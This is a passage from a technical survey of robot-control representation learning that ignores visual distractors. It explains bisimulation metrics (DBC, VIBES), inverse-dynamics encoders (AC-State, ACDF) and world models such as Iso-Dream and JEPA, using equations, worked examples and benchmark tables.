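Limiting the policy to 48 visual tokens raised success considerably, while the variational bottleneck lowered it with either 48 or all 256 tokens. To find out why, Chen and colleagues kept the image the same and swapped the instruction for another task's. With 48 tokens, the visual information passed to the rest of the policy changed by 49.7 percent. With 256 it changed by only 5.4 percent, so the policy received nearly the same description of the scene whatever the task. Adding the variational bottleneck to the 48 tokens cut the change from 49.7 to 13.6 percent. The bottleneck's penalty pulls every token towards the same normal distribution, regardless of which details matter for the instruction.

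With 256 tokens and the variational bottleneck, a classifier could identify the LIBERO-Goal task from the visual tokens 99.9 percent of the time, but the robot completed the task in only a third of its attempts. The tokens still indicated which object to move but had apparently lost the detail needed to move it.

This doesn't count directly against RePo, whose penalty compares the latent state with a forecast based on the past. Anything predictable therefore adds little to the penalty after the first frame. The variational bottleneck compares the latent state with a fixed bell curve, so the same information adds to the penalty in every frame. Encoding which of 88 scenes is the fixed background would add 323 bits over 50 frames, compared with 6.5 under RePo. This gives the policy a much stronger reason to drop the background, but the penalty for encoding the position of a stationary cube would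 increase in the same way.

The token budget is a loose limit on information, since 48 tokens of 768 numbers each contain 36,864 numbers, ample room to describe the background. The improvement more likely comes from selecting details according to the instruction than from a shortage of space. The versions with 48 and 256 tokens also differ in how the instruction enters the network, so the number of tokens may not be the only cause. The researchers trained with only one random seed and tried only one strength for the variational penalty, so a weaker penalty might have done less damage.

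These scores also come from standard tasks. LIBERO's test scenes follow the same distribution as its demonstrations, with no new backgrounds or lighting, and Chen and colleagues say they use LIBERO to compare representations, not to measure robustness. The rise from 83.2 to 97.0 percent shows that the token budget helps a policy in familiar scenes. Testing whether it also makes the policy more resilient to distractors would require scenes with unfamiliar distractors.

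## Deep Bisimulation for Control, which groups images by their consequences

RePo's information bottleneck limits how much the latent state can record, but it does not specify which images should share a latent state. Bisimulation does this by treating two images as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent images afterwards, however different they look. Computer scientists first used the concept to compare systems of interacting processes. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), a reinforcement learning method from 2020, uses bisimulation to train an image encoder.

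### Equivalent images and distances between images

A bisimulation relation sorts images into groups. Whenever images $x_i$ and $x_j$ are in the same group, two conditions must hold for every action $a$ and every group $G$:

$$R(x_i,a) = R(x_j,a), \qquad P(G \mid x_i,a) = P(G \mid x_j,a)$$

$R$ is the reward and $P(G \mid x,a)$ is the probability that the next image falls in group $G$. Suppose two frames of the cube-pushing robot show the arm and cube in the same positions, but the television shows the news in one and a football match in the other. Any given push earns the same reward and moves the cube the same way in both frames, so they can share a group. A frame with the cube somewhere else usually can't be in that group.

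Many relations meet these conditions, including the useless one that puts every image in its own group. The relation with the fewest groups discards the most information while keeping everything needed to act optimally.

A strict relation is impractical for robots, because a reward difference of one millionth is enough to separate two images. The bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance:

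$$d(x_i,x_j) = \max_a \Big( |R(x_i,a) - R(x_j,a)| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot \mid x_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid x_j,a)\big) \Big)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. $W$ measures this distance with $d$ itself, so the definition of $d$ is recursive. One can compute $d$ by setting it to zero everywhere and applying the formula until $d$ stops changing.

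Suppose the robot has only one action, which pushes the cube one place towards the spot. The reward is 1 at every step while the cube is on the spot and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A cube on the spot and a cube one push away differ in reward by 1 and have the same next position, so the distance between them is 1. For cubes one and two pushes away, the reward is 0 in both cases, but their next positions are the pair just compared, whose distance is 1, so their own distance is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Two frames that differ only in the television have equal rewards, and their next frames also differ only in the television, so their distance stays at zero in every round of the calculation. Luo and colleagues prove this for any exogenous block Markov decision process.

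With the weights used here, the optimal long-term values of two images differ by no more than the distance between them, so images at distance zero can be merged without changing the optimal value. In the example, the three cube positions have values of 10, 9 and 8.1, and the gaps between these values equal the distances.

### Training the encoder to match the distances

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced DBC. They train an encoder so that the distance between two latent states $z_i$ and $z_j$ approximates the bisimulation distance between the images. The method draws a batch of stored experience, shuffles a copy of it to form random pairs, and minimises

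$$L = \Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_i, a_i),\, \hat{P}(\cdot \mid \bar{z}_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2$$

The first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the two latent states. The other two terms form the target: the difference in reward, plus the discounted difference between the predicted next latent states. The bars mean that training does not adjust the encoder through those inputs. The predictor $\hat{P}$ outputs a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent number, and for such curves $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, has a simple formula:

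$$W_2 = \sqrt{\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_i - \sigma_j \rVert^2}$$

DBC trains the policy, the encoder and the predictor in turn. It trains the policy with SAC, and the loss for SAC's value estimate also updates the encoder. DBC uses the predictor only to train the encoder, not to plan.

The loss works on any two images, so it doesn't need recordings of the same movement in front of two backgrounds, which RePo's adaptation step requires. But it depends heavily on the reward. If every stored reward is zero, the encoder can collapse, giving every image the same latent state, and still have a loss of zero. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) raises a similar objection to SimSR, a later method in this family whose objective also depends entirely on the reward.

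### The first results on video backgrounds and a simulated highway

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine DeepMind Control Suite tasks with three backgrounds: the original, coloured circles drifting like gas molecules, and natural videos. On the original background, a method that reconstructs the image generally did best. With the circles, DBC's returns held steady while those of the other methods began to fall. With natural videos, DBC did substantially better than the rest. An agent trained with only the circles also worked when tested with the videos.

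The researchers averaged the images from ten neighbouring latent states to see what the encoder had grouped together. The robot was sharp in the averaged image and the background was blurred, so the neighbours shared a pose but had different backgrounds.

The most realistic test was a driving simulator in which a car had to get as far as possible along a highway among 20 other vehicles. Five roof cameras gave it a 300-degree view that included clouds, buildings, shadows and a setting sun. DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a 2019 method that trains the encoder to predict the reward and the next latent state but has no distance loss. DBC's crashes were more violent than DeepMDP's, with an average intensity of 2,673 against 1,958. The learning curves came from only three training runs per method. The latent states of similar traffic situations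 lay close together despite differences in sun and cloud, but this was a visual check, and the experiment did not vary the lighting separately.

### Gaps between the metric and the method

The proof that two images that differ only in the television are at distance zero applies to the exact metric. Finding the maximum over all actions is impractical when actions are continuous, so DBC approximates a different metric that considers only the actions the current policy takes. Luo and colleagues prove that the television still doesn't affect this distance if it doesn't affect the policy's actions, but otherwise it may, even when the policy is optimal.

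For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, pushing earns 0.9 now and nothing later, and waiting earns nothing now and 1 at the next step. Both choices are worth 0.9, so an optimal policy could push when the television shows the news and wait when it shows football. The immediate rewards then differ by 0.9, so the two frames are at least 0.9 apart even though only the television differs. An encoder that reproduces this distance has to record the channel.

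The stored rewards cause a related error because they come from actions that earlier versions of the policy chose, often at random. Suppose that in one arm pose, half of the stored actions earned 1 and half earned 0. The average reward is the same whatever the television shows, so the reward difference should be zero. But the loss compares individual rewards, and the absolute difference between two random draws averages 0.5. RAP, a method from 2022, corrects for this by estimating the variance of each reward and subtracting both variances from the average squared difference, which here gives $0.5 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0$.

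The predicted next states are also approximate, because the learned predictor makes errors and its bell curves may not fit the real outcomes. Freed and colleagues add that DBC's Wasserstein term measures straight-line distance between predicted latent states instead of the bisimulation distance used in the definition. The published code also replaces the formula's absolute reward difference with a Huber distance, which halves the square of any difference below 1, so a reward difference of 0.1 counts as only 0.005.

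The encoder may still learn something useful. But DBC's code also trains it to predict the reward and the next latent state, as DeepMDP does, so a good return doesn't show that the distance loss was responsible.

### Seven methods in 370 configurations

In 2025, Luo and colleagues tried to separate these effects by comparing SAC and DeepMDP with five methods that learn such distances, in 370 combinations of task and noise. The agents received camera images in 140 combinations and lists of numbers with irrelevant random numbers added in the other 230.

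DBC consistently came last, while SAC and DeepMDP were strong on both images and lists of numbers. RAP did best on most image tasks, and SimSR did best on most of the others. RAP's success is weak evidence for learned distances, because its published settings, which the study kept, give part of its distance formula a weight of one millionth. Luo and colleagues note that this almost switches the metric learning off.

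The background fills at least 92 percent of the image in these tasks, but the tasks are barely harder with grey driving videos than with a clean background, even for SAC and DeepMDP. The good scores that earlier studies reported with such videos are therefore weak evidence that a distance loss removes distractors.

Layer normalisation had a large effect on returns. It shifts and rescales the numbers in each latent state to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned adjustment. All the image encoders already had it, and removing it lowered returns substantially for every method. Most of the encoders for lists of numbers lacked it, and the table shows how returns changed when the researchers added it, on six tasks with 32 irrelevant numbers of large variance. The returns are averages over the six tasks, calculated from the published results.

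| Method | Distance loss | Reward prediction | Latent prediction | Return | Return with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | No | Yes | 776 | 772 |

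DeepMDP, which has no distance loss, more than doubled its return with layer normalisation and matched SimSR. DBC uses the same type of predictor and the same two prediction losses as DeepMDP, but adds a distance loss. Its return was less than half of DeepMDP's, so the distance loss seems to have lowered the return in this setting.

SimSR gained nothing from layer normalisation, probably because it already scales every latent state to length 1. This limits its distances to between 0 and 2, whereas the true distances can exceed 100 on these tasks. SimSR therefore can't reproduce the metric accurately, and its high returns must come from something else. Performance dropped sharply when Luo and colleagues removed SimSR's latent prediction loss.

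### The denoising factor and the isolated encoder

Returns are an indirect measure of whether an encoder ignores distractors, so the study also used what Luo and colleagues call the denoising factor, $(N - P)/(N + P)$. $P$ is the average distance the latent state moves when the distractor changes but the robot's pose stays the same, and $N$ is the average distance it moves when the observation is replaced with one from another moment. If $P = 2$ and $N = 6$, the factor is $(6-2)/(6+2) = 0.5$. The researchers estimated the factor from 16 examples of each kind per observation.

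The factor depends on which poses the policy visits, so comparing it between agents with different policies can mislead. To avoid this, the researchers had a SAC agent collect data using its own encoder, and trained a second encoder on that data with only the distance loss. The second encoder had no influence on the agent's behaviour. If a method needed a predictor, the researchers trained one without letting its training change the encoder. This setup shows what the distance loss contributes by itself, on data from the same kind of agent for every method.

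The distance losses filtered out some noise, but training the second encoder on latent prediction alone filtered out more. Layer normalisation widened the gap because it helped latent prediction much more. Adding a distance loss to latent prediction generally brought no further improvement. MICo had particularly low scores because, under its definition, two identical situations can have a nonzero distance if their outcomes are random.

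These isolated experiments mostly used the six tasks whose inputs are lists of numbers, so they are less conclusive about images. The study also kept each method's published settings, which suit clean and grey image backgrounds, and a method might do better with settings chosen for each kind of noise. The extra loss does make updates slower. On images, a DBC update took 2.03 times as long as a SAC update, while a DeepMDP update took 1.44 times as long.

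### World models that still use a distance

Some researchers have combined distances with other training signals. HRSSM, the world model from *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, masks random blocks of the image over several frames. It trains one copy of its networks on the masked images and uses a second, slowly updated copy to supply stable targets. It also applies a bisimulation loss with an adjustable weight to the latent states, and it has no pixel decoder. Masking can hide a detail that the robot needs, and a distance computed with a poor predictor may not filter anything out. HRSSM's designers combined masking with the bisimulation loss in the hope that each would make up for the other's weakness.

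*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a second encoder to a world model that predicts latent states without reconstructing images. These latent states can contain nuisance information, so the second encoder maps them to a smaller space where distances approximate a policy-dependent bisimulation metric. The system plans its actions in that smaller space.

### VIBES, which tests whether the latent state is sufficient

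VIBES, the method of Freed and colleagues, does not estimate distances. It starts from the two conditions in the definition of a bisimulation relation and measures how far the latent state is from satisfying them. With $z$ for latent states, $x$ for images and $a$ for actions, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_t \left[ \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t) + \ln \frac{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{q(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x_{<t}, a_{<t})} \right]$$

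The first term, which the paper calls reward sufficiency, favors accurate predictions of the reward from the latent state. The second, called dynamics sufficiency, compares two forecasts of the next latent state. The world model makes forecast $p$ from the previous latent state and action, while a separate adversary network makes forecast $q$ from the full history of images, latent states and actions. If the adversary forecasts better, the latent state must be missing something that the history contains.

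Suppose the latent state records where the cube is but not whether it is sliding left or right, so the world model gives each direction a probability of one half. The adversary can compare earlier images, so it predicts the direction with certainty. The second term is then $\ln 0.5$, or about $-0.69$. If the latent state also records the direction, the term rises to zero, so the encoder learns to include it.

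Leaving a television out of the latent state doesn't affect this comparison, because neither network has to predict the television. Dreamer's loss, by contrast, penalises this omission, because the decoder then can't reconstruct the television.

In practice the adversary learns alongside the world model, and its learning rate is higher than the encoder's so that its forecasts stay close to the best it could make. On the cheetah task, its advantage over the world model shrank about fifteenfold during training but never disappeared. The adversary accounts for more than half of the 3.3 million parameters in VIBES, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

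### Where the pressure to forget comes from

Freed and colleagues prove that, with an ideal adversary, the objective equals a constant minus two penalties. One penalty is the error of the world model's predictions compared with the best that the latent state allows. The other is

$$\Delta = \sum_t \Big[ I(z_t;\, \text{history} \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) + I(r_t;\, \text{history} \mid z_t, a_t) \Big]$$

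This is the information that the history adds about the next latent state and the reward, beyond what the latent state already contains. When both penalties can reach zero, every optimal encoder groups histories by a bisimulation relation.

The theorem doesn't specify which relation, so an encoder that keeps the whole history, including the television, also qualifies. An encoder that records only part of a film may do worse than one that records all or none of it, since earlier frames could help the adversary predict the next one. Dropping the film or recording more of it can fix this.

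The pressure to drop it comes from the latent state's limited capacity. The encoder outputs 50 numbers, scaled so that together they form a vector of length 1, and the system adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. By the standard formula for a noisy communication channel, such a latent state can carry at most

$$\frac{50}{2} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1/50}{0.01^2}\right) = 25 \log_2 201 \approx 191 \text{ bits}$$

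at each step. Whatever the encoder spends on the television leaves less precision for the robot.

By this calculation the limit is rather loose. Identifying one of the 88 rooms in Realistic ManiSkill takes 6.5 bits, so the room's identity would easily fit within it. The penalty for prediction error may also help, because a small world model has more difficulty predicting a latent state full of moving scenery. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the effect of the bottleneck, so evidence that VIBES discards distractors has to come from experiments.

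The same noise also rules out the theorem's ideal case. Any history could have produced any latent value, if only with a tiny probability, so exact sufficiency would require rewards that don't depend on the history. In practice the noise is small, and training can still bring $\Delta$ close to zero.

### Scores on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues used the easy version of the suite that varies the background, colours and camera. Four background videos played during training and four others during testing, so the scores measure performance with unseen backgrounds. The table gives average returns after 500,000 simulation steps.

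| Method | Mean | Ball in cup | Cart and pole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 696 | 489 | 670 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without adversary | 606 | 593 | 658 | 436 | 469 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 651 | 454 | 688 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 798 | 499 | 423 | 713 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES with redrawing | 417 | 144 | 543 | 469 | 347 | 360 | 639 |
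| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 339 | 309 | 33 | 332 | 547 |
| DBC | 68 | 99 | 119 | 62 | 10 | 89 | 29 |

VIBES had the highest mean, and it doesn't use image augmentation. DBC's mean of 68 is consistent with its last place in the 2025 study. CoRe, a world model from 2021, learns by predicting each latent state, matching the prediction to the real state and distinguishing it from others. CoRe's scores come from its own paper, while Freed and colleagues ran the other methods in the table themselves.

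More than half of VIBES's lead over HRSSM comes from the reacher task, in which an arm has to touch a target that appears in a new place each time. The target doesn't respond to the arm, so encoders that concentrate on what the robot controls tend to discard it, as STARWM did in a similar task. VIBES has to predict the reward, which depends on the target, and both versions without a decoder solved reacher. On the other five tasks, the differences between VIBES and HRSSM were too small to be statistically significant with five training runs per method.

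Removing the adversary lowered the return on every task, though the difference was statistically significant only for the ball, the cheetah and the overall mean. The version without the adversary still had a slightly higher mean return than HRSSM. Freed and colleagues suggest that the adversary matters little when the image shows everything relevant and the physics is deterministic. The best forecast from the full history is then always equally certain, so the adversary's term is constant. The adversary matters more when a moving camera or background obscures the robot.

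The version with redrawing keeps the architecture of VIBES but replaces the adversary with a decoder, as in Dreamer. Its mean of 417 is well below the full method's 701, which supports the claim that the training objective matters. But it beats DreamerV3 by 140 points with a similar objective, so part of the gap between VIBES and DreamerV3 must come from the network design. Redrawing hardly changed the score on the cheetah task and slightly raised it on the walker task, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

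### Which images end up close together

A high return on unseen videos doesn't show what VIBES encodes, so Freed and colleagues rendered each of ten reacher movements in front of ten videos. When they mapped the latent states to two dimensions, the points shifted clearly with the movement but hardly with the video.

Some nearest neighbours in the latent space had the arm and target in different positions, but one arrangement was a rotated copy of the other. Rotating the arm and target together around the centre doesn't change the best sequence of actions or the rewards, so the two arrangements are bisimilar. The encoder had apparently learned this symmetry and discarded the absolute angle along with the background.

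On the cube-lifting task in Realistic ManiSkill, 8.0 percent of a latent state's neighbours came from the same background room with VIBES, compared with 40.9 percent with the larger DreamerV3. On the tap-turning task, the shares were 5.6 and 41.0 percent. The test shows whether the room dominates the distances between latent states. A probe might still recover the room from a latent state whose neighbours come from many different rooms.

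### Learning for one reward

Bisimulation defines irrelevance relative to a particular reward, so, like RePo, it has difficulty with new tasks. An encoder trained for pushing the cube may not encode a mug that someone later asks the robot to fetch. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES has to learn a new latent state when the reward changes.

An encoder trained for one reward can sometimes be reused for another. Zhang and colleagues trained DBC on the walker's walking task, froze the encoder, and then successfully trained new policies for standing and running. They prove that an encoder which matches the exact metric keeps every factor that affects current or future reward, so it also suits any new reward that depends only on those factors. Walking and running both depend on forward speed and whatever produces it. The same encoder would not help a robot pick up objects, because objects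 don't affect the reward for walking.

One way to avoid this dependence is to define equivalence without rewards. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) introduces action-bisimulation, which groups situations by how the agent's actions affect them, immediately and over later steps. Such an encoder can be trained before a reward is specified and can serve several tasks. But the agent's actions never affect the target in the reacher task, so this training alone does not require the encoder to record it.

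## A robot arm that learned to represent only what it controls

AC-State also trains an encoder without a reward. Lamb, Islam and colleagues based it on inverse dynamics, or inferring actions from latent states, in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022). They wanted the encoder to keep only what the agent's actions can influence and anything that changes the effect of those actions. Their main test used a real robot arm with so few possible positions that they could check the result exactly.

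### Six hours in front of a television

The arm moved between positions in a three-by-three grid, with virtual walls between some of them. It had five actions: forward, reverse, left, right and stay. If a wall blocked a move, the arm stayed where it was. It took random actions for six hours, and a camera photographed it after each one, producing 14,000 samples. The arm had no task and no reward, and nobody reset it.

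The scene contained several distractors:

- A large television played a looped 4K video at double speed.
- Four drinking-bird toys rocked back and forth.
- A lamp changed colour and streamer lights flashed.
- People moved about in the background.

In the last half hour, the researchers moved or removed some of the distractors. The only lighting changes they describe came from the lamp and the streamers, and they did not measure the effect of the lights separately. The camera took each picture after the arm had stopped, which made the encoder's task easier because a single image showed everything that determined the next position.

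### Guessing the first of several actions

AC-State takes two images that are $k$ steps apart and trains a network to guess the first action taken between them:

$$L = -\ln p\big(a_t \mid f(x_t),\, f(x_{t+k}),\, k\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and training picks $k$ at random between 1 and a maximum horizon $K$. The network's input doesn't include the later actions, so it often can't predict the first one with certainty.

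An encoder that kept the whole image would also do well on this loss, so AC-State adds an information bottleneck in two stages. The first adds noise and penalises information about the image. The second replaces the result with the nearest entry in a limited list of learned codes, so every image becomes one of a small number of latent states. The idealised version of AC-State uses the encoder with the fewest distinct states among all those that allow the best possible guesses.

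The television can't improve the guess. Suppose the arm goes from position $s$ to $s'$ in $k$ steps while the television goes from frame $\xi$ to $\xi'$, and the policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid x, x') = \frac{q(x' \mid s', \xi')\, p(\xi' \mid \xi)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b q(x' \mid s', \xi')\, p(\xi' \mid \xi)\, p(s' \mid s, b)\, \pi(b \mid s)} = \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b p(s' \mid s, b)\, \pi(b \mid s)}$$

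The two factors involving the television are the same for every action, so they cancel. An encoder that records the television needs more codes but doesn't predict the action any better.

The cancellation works only if the policy does not depend on the television, which random actions ensure. If an operator instead moved the arm left whenever the weather report came on, the policy would be $\pi(a \mid s, \xi)$, and the network could use the television to help predict the action.

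Liu and colleagues tested what happens without that protection, using lists of numbers instead of images. They ranked the inputs by how much a multi-step inverse model relied on them and kept the highest-ranked ones. When a hidden signal influenced both the actions and 12 irrelevant numbers, this procedure kept an average of 3.4 of the 12. In a separate reaching task, two of the six inputs selected this way were distractors. The return was 28, compared with 929 when they selected the inputs by randomising the actions.

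### Why one step is not enough

Many earlier methods used a one-step loss, with $k$ always equal to 1. Lamb and colleagues show how this can fail on the arm's grid, which has near, middle and far rows. Suppose walls separate the three middle positions, so the arm can enter or leave each one only from the near or far row. Suppose also that the encoder gives all three the same latent state, $M$.

| Real move | What the network receives | Action |
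|---|---|---|
| Near left to middle left | Near left, $M$ | Forward |
| Near right to middle right | Near right, $M$ | Forward |
| Middle left to far left | $M$, far left | Forward |
| Middle centre to near centre | $M$, near centre | Reverse |
| None, in the middle row | $M$, $M$ | Stay, or a blocked move left or right |

The network can identify every action that moves the arm without distinguishing which middle position was involved. The last row is ambiguous, but it would be just as ambiguous with separate latent states, because the images don't show whether the action was to stay or to move into a wall. Separating the three positions therefore doesn't lower the one-step loss, and the bottleneck favours merging them.

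With $k = 2$, the merger makes the network's predictions of the first action worse. Suppose the near row has no walls and the arm starts at its centre. To reach the middle left in two steps, the arm must go left and then forward, while reaching the middle right requires going right and then forward. If both destinations have the latent state $M$, the network can't determine whether the first action was left or right.

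The encoder Lamb and colleagues trained with the one-step loss did confuse the three middle positions. They compared it with AC-State and three other baselines: a contrastive method, an autoencoder that reconstructs the current image, and a generative model that predicts the next one. The position column shows how often a probe correctly identified the arm's position. The movement error measures how much the transitions between learned states differ from the arm's real ones. The last column gives a decoder's error in reconstructing the image from the latent state, so a high value suggests that the latent state holds little of the background.

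| Method | Position identified (%) | Movement error (%) | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 33.05 | 66.1 | 45.20 |
| Autoencoder | 20.82 | 82.2 | 50.56 |
| Next-image prediction | 21.30 | 76.4 | 65.48 |
| One-step inverse | 86.75 | 16.6 | 88.70 |
| AC-State | 99.83 | 0.52 | 88.04 |

Guessing would identify the position 11 percent of the time, so the autoencoder, which grouped images that looked alike, did only slightly better than chance. AC-State identified the position almost perfectly. When the researchers reconstructed images from AC-State's latent states, the arm appeared in the right place, and the television and lamp were blank.

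The one-step encoder did better than the counterexample predicts. A random policy visits all nine positions about equally often, so completely merging three of them would limit the probe's accuracy to about 78 percent. The score of 86.75 suggests that the encoder only partially merged them. The image errors show that the one-step loss removed the background about as well as AC-State did. The extra steps mattered because they preserved the arm's position.

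All the images came from one recording session, and the table has no separate scores for the final half hour with its rearranged distractors. The experiment therefore shows that AC-State can learn with distractors present, but provides little evidence of how well the encoder would work in an unfamiliar room.

In a simulated test, Lamb and colleagues placed nine mazes side by side, each with an identical-looking agent, and gave AC-State the actions of only one. Some actions sent that agent back to the start, which made exploration hard. AC-State explored all 68 positions in its maze, while the best baseline explored 25. The other agents' movements had no connection with the actions AC-State was given, so recording them would not have helped it. The network design may also have helped. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) write in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that it seems particularly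 well suited to filtering out the other mazes.

### What the guarantee requires

Lamb and colleagues also offered a proof that the smallest encoder with the best possible guesses recovers exactly the endogenous state. It describes the limit of unlimited data and perfect training, and it makes several assumptions:

- The endogenous state and the actions each have finitely many values.
- An action taken in a given endogenous state always has the same result.
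- The world is an exogenous block Markov decision process, so the nuisance runs independently of the actions and each image reveals the full state.
- The policy that collects the data ignores the nuisance and tries every action in every endogenous state.
- The agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within $D$ steps, and the horizon $K$ is at least $D$.

The arm on its grid fits these assumptions well, but most robots don't. Their joints move continuously, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. Ten objects with nine possible places each have about 3.5 billion arrangements. The last assumption also excludes irreversible events, such as breaking a glass.

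Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) does not require action labels but still assumes deterministic control. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use a one-step inverse loss with continuous actions and note that none of these guarantees applies to their model.

### The 2024 correction

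Levine and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. A horizon of $D$ steps can be too short, and for some systems no horizon is long enough.

One of their examples amounts to a robot on two loops of track that share a junction, A. At A, action L sends the robot to B and action R sends it to D. From B it moves to C and back to A, and from D to E and back to A, whichever action it takes.

One or two steps after the junction, the robot is at B or C if it chose L, and at D or E if it chose R. After three steps it is back at A, whichever loop it took. The inverse loss therefore only requires the encoder to record which loop the robot is on, and the smallest encoder merges B with C and D with E. This encoder is useless for planning the return to A, because it doesn't distinguish B from C, which is one step closer. A larger $K$ doesn't help, because the choice has no effect after the robot returns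 to A.

Their repaired method, ACDF, adds a latent prediction loss:

$$L_{\text{ACDF}} = -\ln p(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+k}, k) \;-\; \ln p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

If B and C share a latent state, the next latent state is A half the time and the same merged state the other half. The second term then averages at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for steps from B or C. Giving B and C separate latent states reduces it to zero. Latent prediction alone would also allow the encoder to collapse, but a collapsed encoder would have a high inverse loss.

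Levine and colleagues tested both methods on images of nine tracks with 40 positions each, where the controlled agent could return to a position only after a multiple of ten steps. They counted a training run as successful if plans made with the learned states reached the goal in at least 98 percent of trials. AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. On a version of the original maze, both methods succeeded in all 20 runs.

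The horizon can also be too short in systems without such a fixed rhythm. If one loop takes three steps and the other takes two, any place is at most three steps from any other, but AC-State needs a horizon of four to tell all the places apart. Levine and colleagues prove that $2D^2 + D$ steps are always enough in such systems, or 21 steps for $D = 3$.

They describe these failures as edge cases. A horizon of $D$ is sufficient if the agent can stay put in at least one state. The robot arm had a "stay" action, so the correction doesn't undermine its result.

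They also considered guessing every action between the two images instead of only the first. This solves the two-loop example but fails on another. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) combines a similar loss on the whole action sequence with latent prediction.

Even ACDF can merge positions that a person would want to keep separate. Lamb and colleagues describe a ring of six positions in which the agent moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise at every step. An encoder could merge each position with the one opposite. Opposite positions are three steps apart, so from a given start the agent can be at only one of the two after $k$ steps. Because the network is given $k$, the merger does not increase the inverse loss at any horizon. It does not increase the prediction loss either, because the merged positions form a ring of three in which each action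 still has one outcome.

This smaller encoder is correct by Levine and colleagues' definition. The agent alternates between odd and even positions whatever it does, so the alternation counts as exogenous, like a ticking clock. But if one of the six positions had a charger, the agent would need to know whether it was at the charger or at the opposite position.

### The goal marker and the oncoming car

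A robot may need information about things it can't control, such as the charger. Lamb and colleagues give the example of an arm with a red block and a blue block. The arm can move the blocks, so their positions and weights belong in the endogenous state. Their colours don't affect any movement, so the encoder can drop them, and the arm then can't follow an instruction to fetch the red block. The encoder can also drop a goal marker painted on the table. STARWM had similar trouble with the fixed target in its reaching task.

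An oncoming car is harder to classify. It can block or hit the robot, which changes what the robot's actions do, so by definition it belongs in the endogenous state. But other drivers are unpredictable, which violates the assumption of deterministic control. A distant car also has no effect on the next few steps, so an encoder with a short horizon may omit it when braking would help.

Training on recordings of human drivers may make the encoder keep information about an approaching car after all. People brake when a car approaches, so this information helps the network predict the action. But the loss also falls when the encoder keeps information that predicts the action only by coincidence, such as the weather report.

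One remedy, which Lamb and colleagues recommend for tasks that end as soon as the robot earns its reward, is to train the encoder to predict rewards as well. If the robot instead has to keep trying until it fetches the red block, colour affects what happens next and becomes part of the endogenous state. But predicting rewards ties the encoder to one reward again, as in RePo and DBC.

Another approach keeps the uncontrollable part and lets the policy use it. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, split Dreamer's latent state into a part $s$ that responds to actions and a part $z$ that changes by itself, with an inverse dynamics loss on $s$. Since $z$ doesn't depend on the robot's actions, the model can forecast it before the policy chooses one. For driving, the policy receives

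$$e_t = s_t + \sum_{i=0}^{\tau} w_i\, z_{t+i}$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are largest for the forecasts that best match $s_t$. The policy can therefore respond to where another car is about to be.

When the uncontrollable part is only clutter, the policy receives $s$ alone. With video backgrounds, this version scored 911 on the walking task and 659 on the cheetah task, compared with 655 and 475 for DreamerV2. The designer has to choose the version for each task.

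The first version of Iso-Dream also assumes that other cars ignore the robot. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023) extends the method to cases where those cars occasionally react.

A goal can also be given to the planner separately, so the encoder doesn't need to record a marker on the table. *CF-JEPA* takes an image of the desired outcome and searches for actions that bring the controllable part of its latent state close to that of the goal image. This works for goals such as a particular arm pose, but it doesn't help the robot avoid an oncoming car.

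## LeWorldModel, which predicts features and is drawn to fixed backgrounds

CF-JEPA, which plans by comparing the controllable part of its latent state with a goal image, modifies a simpler world model called LeWorldModel. Both are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA learns by predicting its own next latent state. Unlike Dreamer, it does not reconstruct the image, and unlike RePo and DBC, it needs no reward.

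A JEPA has no decoder, so its encoder doesn't have to record the pixels of a television in the background. It tends to ignore backgrounds that change unpredictably, but its latent state can end up encoding a fixed background instead of the robot.

### Two loss terms and a goal image

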